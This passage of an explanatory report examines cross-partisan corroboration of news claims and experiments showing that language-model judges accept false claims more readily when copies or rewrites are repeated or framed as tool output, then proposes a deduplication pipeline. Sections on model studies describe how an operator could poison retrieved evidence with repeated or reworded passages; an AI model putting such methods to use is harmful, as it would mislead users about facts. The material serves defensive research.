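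In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, also published in 2019, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from whether they mostly edited liberal or conservative topics. Articles with a balance of committed editors from both sides scored higher on Wikipedia's own quality scale than articles edited by one side or by moderates. The difference was clearest for political articles. On the discussion pages, mixed teams argued longer and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies. The study couldn't rule out that better articles attract a wider range of editors. If the arguments did improve the articles, it was because editors challenged each other's sources, which doesn't happen between two newspapers working separately.

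Experiments on AI systems have studied related problems but have not tested the rule itself. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that a majority vote among retrieved pages often amplifies misinformation when false pages outnumber the others, a problem that a cross-partisan rule should reduce. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) gave models one article from each political stance and measured which slanted details they repeated. That design resembles the rule's balanced selection of outlets, but it tested framing and included no planted falsehoods or flood of copies.

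### When both sides make the same mistake

Before the invasion of Iraq, American news outlets on the left and right reported that Iraq had banned weapons. Politicians also seemed to confirm it, and 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted in October 2002 to authorize force. A cross-partisan rule would have treated the claim as well corroborated.

On September 8, 2002, the *New York Times* reported that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminum tubes that American officials believed were for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day. Viewers heard a Republican administration and a newspaper with a liberal reputation agree, but the newspaper's information had come from officials in that administration. Investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were for conventional rockets. In 2004 the *Times* acknowledged that some of its coverage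 had not been rigorous enough.

A reluctant confirmation can lose most of its value as evidence when both papers trust the same officials. In the hotel example, both papers would print a true story 30% of the time and a false one 1.5% of the time. Suppose that, when the story is false, there is a 10% chance that both papers print it because an official they both trust got it wrong. The chance that both print a false story then rises to about 11%. Their combined ratio falls from 20 to 2.6, and the probability that the story is true falls from 69% to 23%.

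Reporters at Knight Ridder, a newspaper company, published doubts about the case for war after talking to intelligence and military officials below the top level. Few other outlets followed up their stories. A rule requiring agreement across the political divide would have treated these doubts as poorly corroborated, although they proved well founded. Checking where each outlet got its information would have been more useful than considering its politics.

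### True stories that one side leaves alone

In October 2020, the *New York Post*, a conservative tabloid, published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Many other newsrooms doubted the material or couldn't examine it. In March 2022, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported that they had authenticated some of the emails. A strict rule would have kept even those emails from counting as genuine for 17 months. PolymarketGuide's reliability test would have been stricter still, since the guide names the *New York Post* as an outlet that tends to lack credibility. Confirming the emails did not confirm every accusation based on them, so each accusation would need its own check.

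Fox News barely covered a story that embarrassed the network. In February 2023, court filings by the voting-machine company Dominion revealed that several Fox hosts and executives had privately dismissed the election fraud claims the network was broadcasting. Fox's media reporter, Howard Kurtz, told viewers that the company had decided he couldn't cover the lawsuit. Anyone who waited for Fox to confirm the story would have overlooked the messages, which were in the court record.

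A bridging system has a similar weakness. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that such algorithms don't correct bias by omission and may neglect verifiable but contested claims. For news, the remedy is to distinguish stories that only one side has reported from stories that the other side disputes. If the allied paper has published evidence that another family owns the hotel, that counts against the story. If it has published nothing, a reader should check the register.

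### Opponents that share an operator

Around the 2016 election, Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran fake American accounts that posed as activists on both sides. In May 2016, one of its Facebook pages promoted a rally against Islam in Houston, and another promoted a rally in support of Muslims at the same place and time. The operators were setting the sides against each other, but they could just as easily have had both pages repeat the same false claim.

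By 2020, people linked to the company had moved on to running news sites. Peace Data presented itself as an independent left-wing outlet and hired real freelance writers. The research company Graphika then described NAEBC, a site for right-wing readers that appeared to belong to the same operation. A program that classified the two sites by their content would have placed them on opposite sides of the political divide and treated any claim they shared as corroborated.

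A program can guard against this by accepting only outlets that were rated before the story appeared and have published for several years. This makes faking an opposing outlet much slower and more expensive. It also excludes honest new outlets and many local ones, which may be the only ones that sent a reporter.

An established name isn't full protection, because operators also copy real outlets. In the Doppelganger campaign, which US officials attributed to the Social Design Agency and other Russian companies, websites imitated the design of the *Washington Post* and Fox News, among others. A system that recognized publishers by their logo or name could have counted matching stories on the two fakes as agreement between left and right. Comparing each site's exact web address with a list of genuine ones would have exposed both.

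Secret funding is harder to detect. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT with covertly sending nearly $10 million to an American company, identified in media reports as Tenet Media, that published videos by well-known conservative commentators. The commentators had real audiences and genuine opinions, and prosecutors said the company had deceived some of them about where the money came from. A rating chart would have correctly placed them on the right, but wouldn't have shown that a foreign government was paying for the videos.

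### Countries without two clear camps

Even in the United States, a left-right scale can miss the division that matters. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes equation to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note two positions instead of one. The first followed the left-right divide. The second was largely unrelated to it, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Including the second position improved the model's predictions of ratings that were not used to fit it.

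The second division affects which notes the public sees. Among heavily rated notes on which left and right hardly disagreed, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the withheld notes may simply have been worse.

For news outlets, the larger risk is agreement that comes from a shared bias. A far-left site and a far-right site may both distrust health agencies and welcome the same rumor about a vaccine. Their agreement would satisfy a rule based on left and right, even though neither site would be reluctant to publish. Working out whom the claim hurts and then looking for outlets that trust those people avoids the problem without a left-right scale.

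Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the single line that Community Notes infers matched the main political division in all 13 countries they studied, including Japan, Brazil and Poland. Those countries have many X users, and the result may not apply where religion, language, ethnicity or caste divides people in several directions at once. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged extreme caution in such places in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). If the algorithm measures the wrong division, members of the majority may agree on a note that misleads people about a minority. The board also recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. Meta is implementing the board's first recommendation in part, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (2026).

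In international disputes, the opposing sides may be countries. PolymarketGuide gives the example of Cambodia's claim in July 2025 that Thai jets had bombed temple sites, which Thai reports denied. Confirmation from a Thai newspaper would have been strong evidence, whatever the paper's position in domestic politics. The rule can't work in countries where the government allows no outlet that could make such an admission. An exiled newspaper may be independent of such a government, but it would rarely be reluctant to embarrass it.

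Small countries may have clear political camps but too few news outlets. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar shortage among the people who rate notes on X. X displayed 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% worldwide. When they adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters explained the gap. A rule that requires two outlets from each side could likewise reject a true story in Greek that it would accept in English.

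### The charge of false balance

The cross-partisan rule determines how much confidence news reports justify in a factual claim. It asks for confirmation from both sides, but it doesn't require giving them equal space. It therefore doesn't call for false balance, the journalists' term for presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favors one. A chatbot that finds the hotel purchase confirmed by the minister's own allies can state it as a fact without quoting someone who denies it.

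The more serious complaint is that the rule lets either side veto a fact by refusing to report it. DiResta criticizes Community Notes for this, because one political faction kept the correction off the posts by refusing to accept the Los Angeles vote count. A cross-partisan rule would do the same damage if it withheld a claim because the two sides didn't agree on it.

Agreement between opposing outlets can raise confidence in a claim, but a failure to agree should not invalidate a document, measurement or recording that anyone can inspect. The county's results page was evidence of Pratt's votes regardless of how many conservatives accepted it. Likewise, if every right-leaning newspaper stopped printing global temperatures, the thermometer readings would be unchanged, and a chatbot asked about temperatures should still use them. Requiring agreement is most useful for claims that readers can't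 check themselves, such as what a minister said in a closed meeting, where the main evidence is that reporters say it happened.

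## How language models weigh repeated claims

When a user asks a chatbot what a minister said in a closed meeting, the chatbot can't check directly and has to rely on the reports it finds. Reports that copy one another should count as one source. In most tests, older and smaller language models have treated copies as extra support. Some of the strongest recent models account for shared sources almost perfectly, but only when the prompt states which reports share an origin.

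### Repetition against a more trusted source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented people, buildings and events so that the right answers could not be in the models' training data. They gave each model two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had it choose between the two versions. They then added an invented source to each table and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

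The models favored government agencies, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both types of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, and all of them preferred a table with any named source to one without.

To find out whether repetition could overturn this ranking, the researchers set social media users against a government agency in three ways.

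| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single copy of the table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 points |

The first setup adds a second user and a second copy of the table together, so it can't show which of them persuaded the models. In the other two setups, adding only a second user moved the models by 6 points, while adding only a second copy moved them by 30. A careful reader would give more weight to a second user, who might have found out independently, than to a repeat of the same user's table, which contains nothing new. All 13 models switched to the social media version when the table appeared twice and stayed with the agency when it appeared once.

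An operator might therefore be able to sway such a model by getting the same passage into its context twice, without needing hundreds of sites.

The test forced the models to pick a version without reasoning first. When given the option "Can't be answered", most models assigned it a low probability, although they had no good grounds for choosing either version.

The researchers prompted the models to assess the credibility of each source and told them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

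Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, on conflicts in which one table appeared twice. It learned to give the answers that the original model gave when each table appeared once. When this training was combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in conflicts between a government agency's table and one without a source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training examples had included only newspapers and private individuals, so the model applied what it learned to new kinds of sources.

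Schuster and colleagues tested this on only one model. They also acknowledge that a program could simply delete the duplicates from tables this tidy, which is much harder with rewritten news articles.

### Lies about invented people

In a second experiment, nothing contradicted the repeated claim. Metales and colleagues tested four judges, which are language models that use the evidence in the prompt to decide whether a claim is true. Two were small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, which the researchers ran on their own computers. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to answer "true" or "false" to 80 false claims about invented people. Each claim came with one or more reports from invented outlets.

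| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies from five outlets | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three outlets, each with different wording | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

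The percentages are the share of lies each judge accepted. Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1%. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, since the reports were their only evidence. The figures therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well a judge can tell truth from lies.

Phi4 accepted 21% of the lies after one report and 90% after three copies of it. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But forcing Pro to choose had hidden much of the effect. When the researchers let it answer "unsure," it accepted 11% of the lies after one report and 59% after three copies.

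The variety of outlets also mattered. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the different names. Phi4 accepted more of the lies when one outlet repeated them, and more still when the copies came from different outlets. Neither judge could tell whether the outlets had done their own reporting.

Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2, and it did follow a single user's repeated table. The task may explain the difference, because their models had to prefer one of two conflicting versions, while the judges could reject a claim outright. One experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition will sway the same model in another.

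Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies after ten copies than after three. Prompt length may explain this for Llama 3.2, because its acceptance rate fell to 40% when the researchers mixed three copies with seven reports on other subjects. The same mixture made no real difference to phi4, which accepted 93%. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies reached the length limit before giving a verdict, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate only from 50% to 61%.

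Identical wording may also have lowered acceptance. When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Identical wording would be a poor reason to doubt real news, since many outlets print the same agency story.

An operator can avoid both drops by rewording the copies. Three differently worded reports persuaded phi4 of 97% of the lies and Gemini 2.5 Pro of all of them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a separate test, GroupQA, also showed that paraphrased repetition can persuade models more than distinct supporting documents do.

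### Telling a judge that the reports share a source

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge about the copying. Metales and colleagues tried this in two ways. One was a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The other was a table of each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction.

| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
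|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies with the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three copies with the table | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. The table worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it made no significant difference to phi4.

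Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Three reprints of one story are worth one report, and this judge accepted 64% of the lies after one report, so the note should have brought it back to about that level. Instead, it accepted none of the lies and also rejected every true claim about the invented people. A chatbot that behaved this way would deny a correct story from the Associated Press because many newspapers had printed it.

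The "unsure" option largely solves this problem. With that option and the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" to every claim, which is a reasonable response to a single unverified source.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a claim every time it was given three differently worded reports, but only 36% of the time when a note called them rewrites of one story. A program that wrongly added this note to independent reports would therefore make the judge reject well-supported news more often. Falsely labeling copies as independent had less effect and did not significantly raise acceptance for any judge.

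### Claims about where information came from

Kawada and Kellis studied a different kind of provenance, the stated source of a message. They gave nine open models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer, which appeared either as the output of a software tool or as a remark by the user. All nine adopted the wrong answer more often when it seemed to come from a tool. When it came from the user, the models adopted it more often after "My calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is," even though there was no calculator in either case. The median difference was about 18 percentage points.

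*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also followed false claims about other subjects far more often when the prompt attributed them to a credible outside source than when it presented them only as the user's belief. Models followed the claims more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. Claims presented as the official result of a lookup tool were especially persuasive.

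Anyone who writes a web page can claim such an origin. The blogger could write that "the property register shows" the family's purchase without opening the register. Chatbots also normally receive search results through a tool, so a false page may benefit from the models' trust in tools before its own claims have any effect.

Kawada and Kellis found that models were much less sensitive to repetition than in the other two experiments. Repeating the same wrong tool output up to eight times added little to its effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, eight identical messages had slightly less effect than one. A second message that wasn't an exact repeat did add to the effect, but less than the first.

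These results conflict less than they seem to, probably because repetition matters most when the first report leaves the model's answer uncertain. Before any repetition, a single tool message typically multiplied the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by more than two million, and no other document contradicted it. Schuster and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to choose between two documents, and phi4 usually rejected a claim that only one report supported.

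### The same weakness in people

People also tend to rate a statement as more accurate when they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino described in 1977. Schuster and colleagues compare the models' behavior to this effect and cite later research in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source.

Knowing the facts doesn't fully protect people from believing repeated false claims, as Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015, and the same seems to hold for models. Metales and colleagues tested false claims that contradicted well-known facts, and three copies of a claim raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates are far lower than the rates for claims about invented people, so knowledge helped a good deal.

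The experiments with articles about the Japanese economy are a closer comparison, because they also separated repetition from the number of sources. Citing one expert repeatedly had nearly nine tenths of the effect of citing different experts. In Schuster and colleagues' test, repeating one user's table had about the same share of the effect of showing tables from two users. The tasks were so different that the close match is probably a coincidence. The readers also had more reason than the models to be swayed by repetition, because journalists might have vetted the expert.

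### Tests of newer models

The strongest judge in these experiments was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and much stronger models are now in use. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested four recent models in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI.

Each model had to estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question was yes. The prompt contained six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also gave the strength of the correlation between errors within each source. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability, as well as the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to.

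| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights at the two middle levels almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement at every level and treated three exact copies almost like three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models could reason briefly before answering, but the researchers had turned reasoning off for the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

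Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were exact copies, this made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate. When the reports' errors were unrelated, the instruction made estimates worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it faithfully, and their estimates went from almost perfect to typically about 21 percentage points off, because the later reports they discarded were good evidence.

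*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on fictional scenarios in which sources disagreed, changing one feature at a time. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, repeating a report shifted the model's choices by 2 percentage points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same evidence shifted them by 6. Giving that speaker separate evidence shifted them by 59. This is roughly how a careful reader would respond, and much better than the older models that followed a table because it appeared twice. Separate evidence also had large effects on GPT-5.4 (75 points) and GPT-6 Sol (42 points).

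But the improvement is not dependable. In another set of scenarios from the same study, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by less than one point depending on whether the evidence was independent.

A model can also identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on which one it followed. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* describes a similar problem in medicine, where models gave too much credit to several publications from one clinical trial even though they could identify the shared trial. Asking a chatbot whether two articles share a source is therefore a poor test of whether its answer will take the shared source into account.

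An explicit rule for weighing evidence can narrow the gap. When Zhang and colleagues added such a rule to an organized list of the facts, the effect of separate evidence on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 36 to 58 points. The rule barely increased that model's use of the sources' records, but it did lead two larger Qwen models to use them.

In both studies, the prompt included the source of each report. A web page may credit only "local media", so even a model that weighs shared sources perfectly would first need someone or something to trace them.

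### Outlets that models favor

The cross-partisan rule also requires the chatbot to find outlets on both sides. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) measured the political leaning and quality of the news outlets that AI search systems cited.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |
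| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |

Right-leaning outlets are so rare here that ten independently drawn news citations would include at least one only 3–11% of the time. A chatbot that applied the cross-partisan rule only to the pages it happened to cite would report almost every claim as unconfirmed by right-leaning outlets, so it would have to search for their coverage deliberately.

These shares could reflect the models' preference for left-leaning outlets, their preference for outlets with high quality ratings, or which pages the search returned. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search also tended to cite left-leaning outlets with high credibility ratings.

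A controlled experiment in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a preference. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favored particular outlets. In a second test, using real articles from AllSides, most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models' choices depended more on the name than on the article. Telling the models to disregard the source did little to change their choices.

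Models' preference for names also helps impostors. Khan and colleagues found that models often treat an outlet's name and its web address alike when they look similar, and they warn that attackers could exploit this. The fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites in the Doppelganger campaign copied the features that such a model relies on.

Some models tilt right instead. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarize, so about a third of an unbiased model's output would fall in each category. Most of the models tested overrepresented the right, including two Gemma 3 models that produced right-leaning text 63% and 66% of the time. Smaller Qwen2.5 models produced left-leaning text 44–54% of the time. All four studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the direction may have changed since. The studies also measured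 different steps, and a chatbot could cite mostly left-leaning outlets yet summarize their reporting with a right-leaning slant.

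## Building the checks into an AI system that reads the web

Some language models treat copies as extra support even after a note tells them that the reports share a source. It is safer to remove the copies before a model sees the evidence. A system that does so could handle each claim in seven steps:

1. State the exact claim.
2. Search widely, using several queries, and follow links and credits to earlier pages.
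3. Link reports that copy or rewrite one another into chains.
4. Keep only the earliest report from each chain.
5. Record where each chain's information came from and which political side its outlet is on.
6. Give the remaining reports and this record to a judge.
7. Let the judge answer "true," "false" or "not enough independent evidence," and repeat the steps when new reports appear.

Metales and colleagues tested the linking, the selection of one report per chain, and the judging. No published experiment appears to have tested all seven steps together.

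The exact wording matters because evidence for one part of a claim may not support the rest. "The minister's family secretly bought the hotel" is a claim about both ownership and secrecy. The property register supports the ownership claim, but an entry that anyone can look up is, if anything, evidence against secrecy.

The system should search widely because copies can fill the top of the results. If it read only the five highest-ranked pages about the hotel, all five might be reprints of the blog post. It should collect many pages, link them into chains, and only then choose which reports to put in the judge's prompt.

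### The hotel story in the pipeline

Suppose the search finds all twelve pages. Text matching links the nine reprints into a chain, and the entity-novelty test adds the two rewrites to it. The newspaper report has enough new details to start its own chain. The judge receives the earliest reprint and the newspaper report. If a reprint links to the blog post, the system can show the judge the post instead of the earliest reprint.

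The judge can see from the record of origins that one chain goes back to a blogger who doesn't explain how they learned of the purchase, and the other goes back to the register. The register is nonpartisan, so its entry counts whichever party the newspaper supports.

If the system fails to link a rewrite to its original, the rewrite looks like another source. The table shows the effect on a reader who starts at a probability of 10% and gives each apparent source a likelihood ratio of 3. In the last row, the register report has a ratio of 30 instead.

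| Evidence available | Both rewrites linked | One missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post's chain only | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Blog post's chain and register report | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| The same, with a ratio of 30 for the register | 91% | 97% | 99% |

A miss does the most damage when there is little real evidence. The novelty test missed 9% of phi4's rewrites. If misses were random, at least one of two rewrites would go undetected 17% of the time.

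The system could reduce this risk by counting a report as a separate source only if it explains how its author got the information. A rewrite that credits "local media" would fail this test, but so would an honest story whose reporter had to hide everything about a confidential source.

### What to keep from each chain

Keeping only the earliest report works well for exact copies, because later ones add no information, but less well for reports that share a source and contain separate mistakes, such as three reporters' accounts of one interview with the hotel's manager.

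One alternative is to give each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports. Shao and colleagues calculated that this would reduce the error, compared with the earliest-report rule, from 21 percentage points to about 14 when the reports' errors are unrelated, and from about 11 points to 3 when their correlation is 0.6.

The system should therefore record why it linked the reports. It can discard reprints, but it should keep any new evidence in a rewrite whose author called the hotel. If the system keeps only the earliest report, whoever controls the order of arrival can also choose what the judge reads. An operator might backdate a page to make it look like the original, so a date from a web archive is safer than one on the page.

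Information about a page's owner often never reaches the model. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a site's ownership may be visible in public records or elsewhere on the page but missing from the excerpt that a retrieval system passes on. It proposes checking for such interests before the model writes its answer. Reviewers rate four things from 0 to 1: the publisher's stake in the question, how strongly the page argues for one side, how well it conceals the stake, and how independent it appears. The score is:

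(stake × advocacy × concealment × apparent independence)^(1/4)

A blog secretly run by the minister's rival might get ratings of 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.75, for a score of 0.87. If the rival openly signed the posts, the concealment rating would be 0, which would make the score 0. The score only sets priorities for review, and a low score doesn't prove that a page is independent or accurate.

### Trials in a simulated stream of reports

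Metales and colleagues tested removing copies on a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new claims. A judge decided which claims a small model would learn and reconsidered a claim whenever the evidence changed. Each simulated world contained 500 true claims and 171 lies, with reports arriving over 30 days. Half the true claims had one independent source, 30% had two and 20% had three. A lie spread through ten exact copies of one report, ten rewrites of it, or two colluding sources.

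In this trial the researchers simulated their text-matching program instead of running it on the reports. They chose at random whether each copy was linked, using the program's measured success rates of 92% for edited reprints and zero for rewrites. The table shows the share of claims accepted under each rule.

| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
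| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after two chains | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 28% | 56% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24% | 35% | 64% | 28% |
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4, one per chain | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all reports | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one per chain | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |
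| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reports | 69% | 63% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one per chain | 67% | 47% | – | – |

Removing copies lowered the share of copied lies that each judge accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. Removing copies helped least with Gemini 2.5 Flash because it usually accepted a claim on the basis of a single report.

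Text matching did nothing against reworded lies. The entity-novelty test cut the share of them that phi4 accepted from 67% to 41%, assuming random misses. The share fell to 20% when the researchers instead used the clustered misses they had found in real sets of rewrites. It was 40% when the rewrites included invented details.

With phi4 as the judge, the small model also absorbed fewer of the copied lies about invented people (51%, down from 83%), while learning nearly as many new facts (56%, down from 59%). Which claims were admitted to training mattered much more than how often they were repeated. Training on each claim once, rather than on every copy, reduced the share of these lies absorbed only from 86% to 83%.

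### Trials with real articles

The researchers then inserted the test claims into a collection of 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on it. They put copied lies in real chains of reprints, and reworded lies in sets of ten articles that phi4 had rewritten. To test collusion, they put the same lie into two independent articles about one event. They used only the two small judges.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
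|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied lies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded lies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Colluding lies | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for copied lies is partly circular, as Metales and colleagues acknowledge. They had used the same text-matching program to find the chains of reprints, so it was almost certain to link them again. The program linked 99.9% of the copies, compared with 92% of reprints edited separately. A realistic figure for phi4 is probably between the 9% here and the 33% in the simulated stream. The results for rewrites aren't circular, because phi4 produced the rewrites without using the detectors.

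Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10. Llama 3.2 lost almost a third of the true claims it had accepted, because the copies had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones. Under collusion, where there were no copied false claims to remove, the share of Llama 3.2's accepted claims that were false rose from 23% to 30%.

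Wrongly linked reports were not the main cause of these losses. The detectors merged only 12 of 1,038 independent chains of true claims. In the simulation, raising the rate of wrong merges from 5% to 30% would have lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims from 49% to 42%.

Even when given every report, phi4, the judge, rejected about half of the true claims, so a better judge would recover far more of them than a better detector would. The judge read only each outlet's name and the sentence stating the claim, and a full article might have given it reasons to trust or doubt the claim. The checks have not yet been tested on claims that spread naturally through the news.

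### Why counting chains is not enough

A simpler rule that drops the judge and accepts any claim with two chains admitted 57% of copied lies in the simulated stream, even though the detector linked 92% of copies. The chance that the detector links all ten copies of a lie is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one copy looks like a new source, so the lie passes.

An operator can improve these odds by publishing more copies. With 20 copies, a lie would pass 81% of the time. To keep that rate below 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to link about 99.5% of them.

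Requiring three chains gives limited protection. At least two copies would go undetected 19% of the time if there were ten, and 48% of the time if there were 20. The rule would also reject the 80% of true claims in this stream that had only one or two sources.

On the real articles, the two-chain rule admitted only 1% of copied lies, though that figure is circular in the same way. It admitted 10% of reworded lies, 45% of lies with invented details and 99% of lies from colluding sources. It still rejected half of the true claims.

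That loss depends on how many true claims have a single source, a share the researchers had to assume. When they varied it, they got these results in the simulation:

| True claims with a single source | True claims accepted by the two-chain rule |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |

At the lowest and highest of these shares, showing phi4 one report per chain reduced the copied lies it accepted by 27 to 28 points and the true claims it accepted by at most 2.6 points. Unlike a count of sources, a judge can accept a well-supported claim from one source.

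Adding the two-chain requirement to a good judge also makes it reject many more true claims. The researchers simulated a judge that was right 90% of the time. Alone, it accepted 90% of true claims and 12% of lies. When it also needed two chains, it accepted 44% of true claims and, on the real articles, between 0% and 12% of lies. The 12% was for colluding lies, so the requirement gave no extra protection against the lies it was most needed for.

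### Matching the threshold to the cost of a mistake

The evidence a system should require depends on the harm of stating a false claim and the harm of withholding a true one. It should state a claim as fact if the probability reaches this threshold:

cost of stating it if false / (cost of stating it if false + cost of withholding it if true)

Suppose each claim below starts at a probability of 10% and each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The costs are invented to show how the threshold changes with them.

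| Claim | Cost if false : cost of withholding | Threshold | Independent reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dam may fail tonight | 1 : 4 | 20% | 1 |
| A shop has moved | 1 : 1 | 50% | 2 |
| The minister's family secretly bought a hotel | 9 : 1 | 90% | 4 |

A register report with a ratio of 30 and one ordinary report would together be enough evidence of the hotel's ownership because they raise the probability to 91%, but four reports from one chain would not be enough.

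For the dam, the system would pass on the single report as an unconfirmed warning. The threshold is for deciding whether to act on the claim, so the system should not present a 25% chance of disaster as a certainty.

The harm from withholding a claim depends on how urgent it is. Waiting a day does little harm if a second newspaper is likely to report on the hotel tomorrow, but people below the dam could die if their warning is delayed by a day. The harm from an error also depends on where the claim is used. A false claim is so hard to remove from a trained model that the threshold for including a claim in training data should be higher than for using it in a chatbot's answers.

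Metales and colleagues conclude that a continual learner needs a judge that can wait for more independent evidence. Their judges could only accept or reject a claim each time the evidence changed. In the trial on real articles, removing copies delayed phi4's acceptance of true claims by an average of only 0.1 days.

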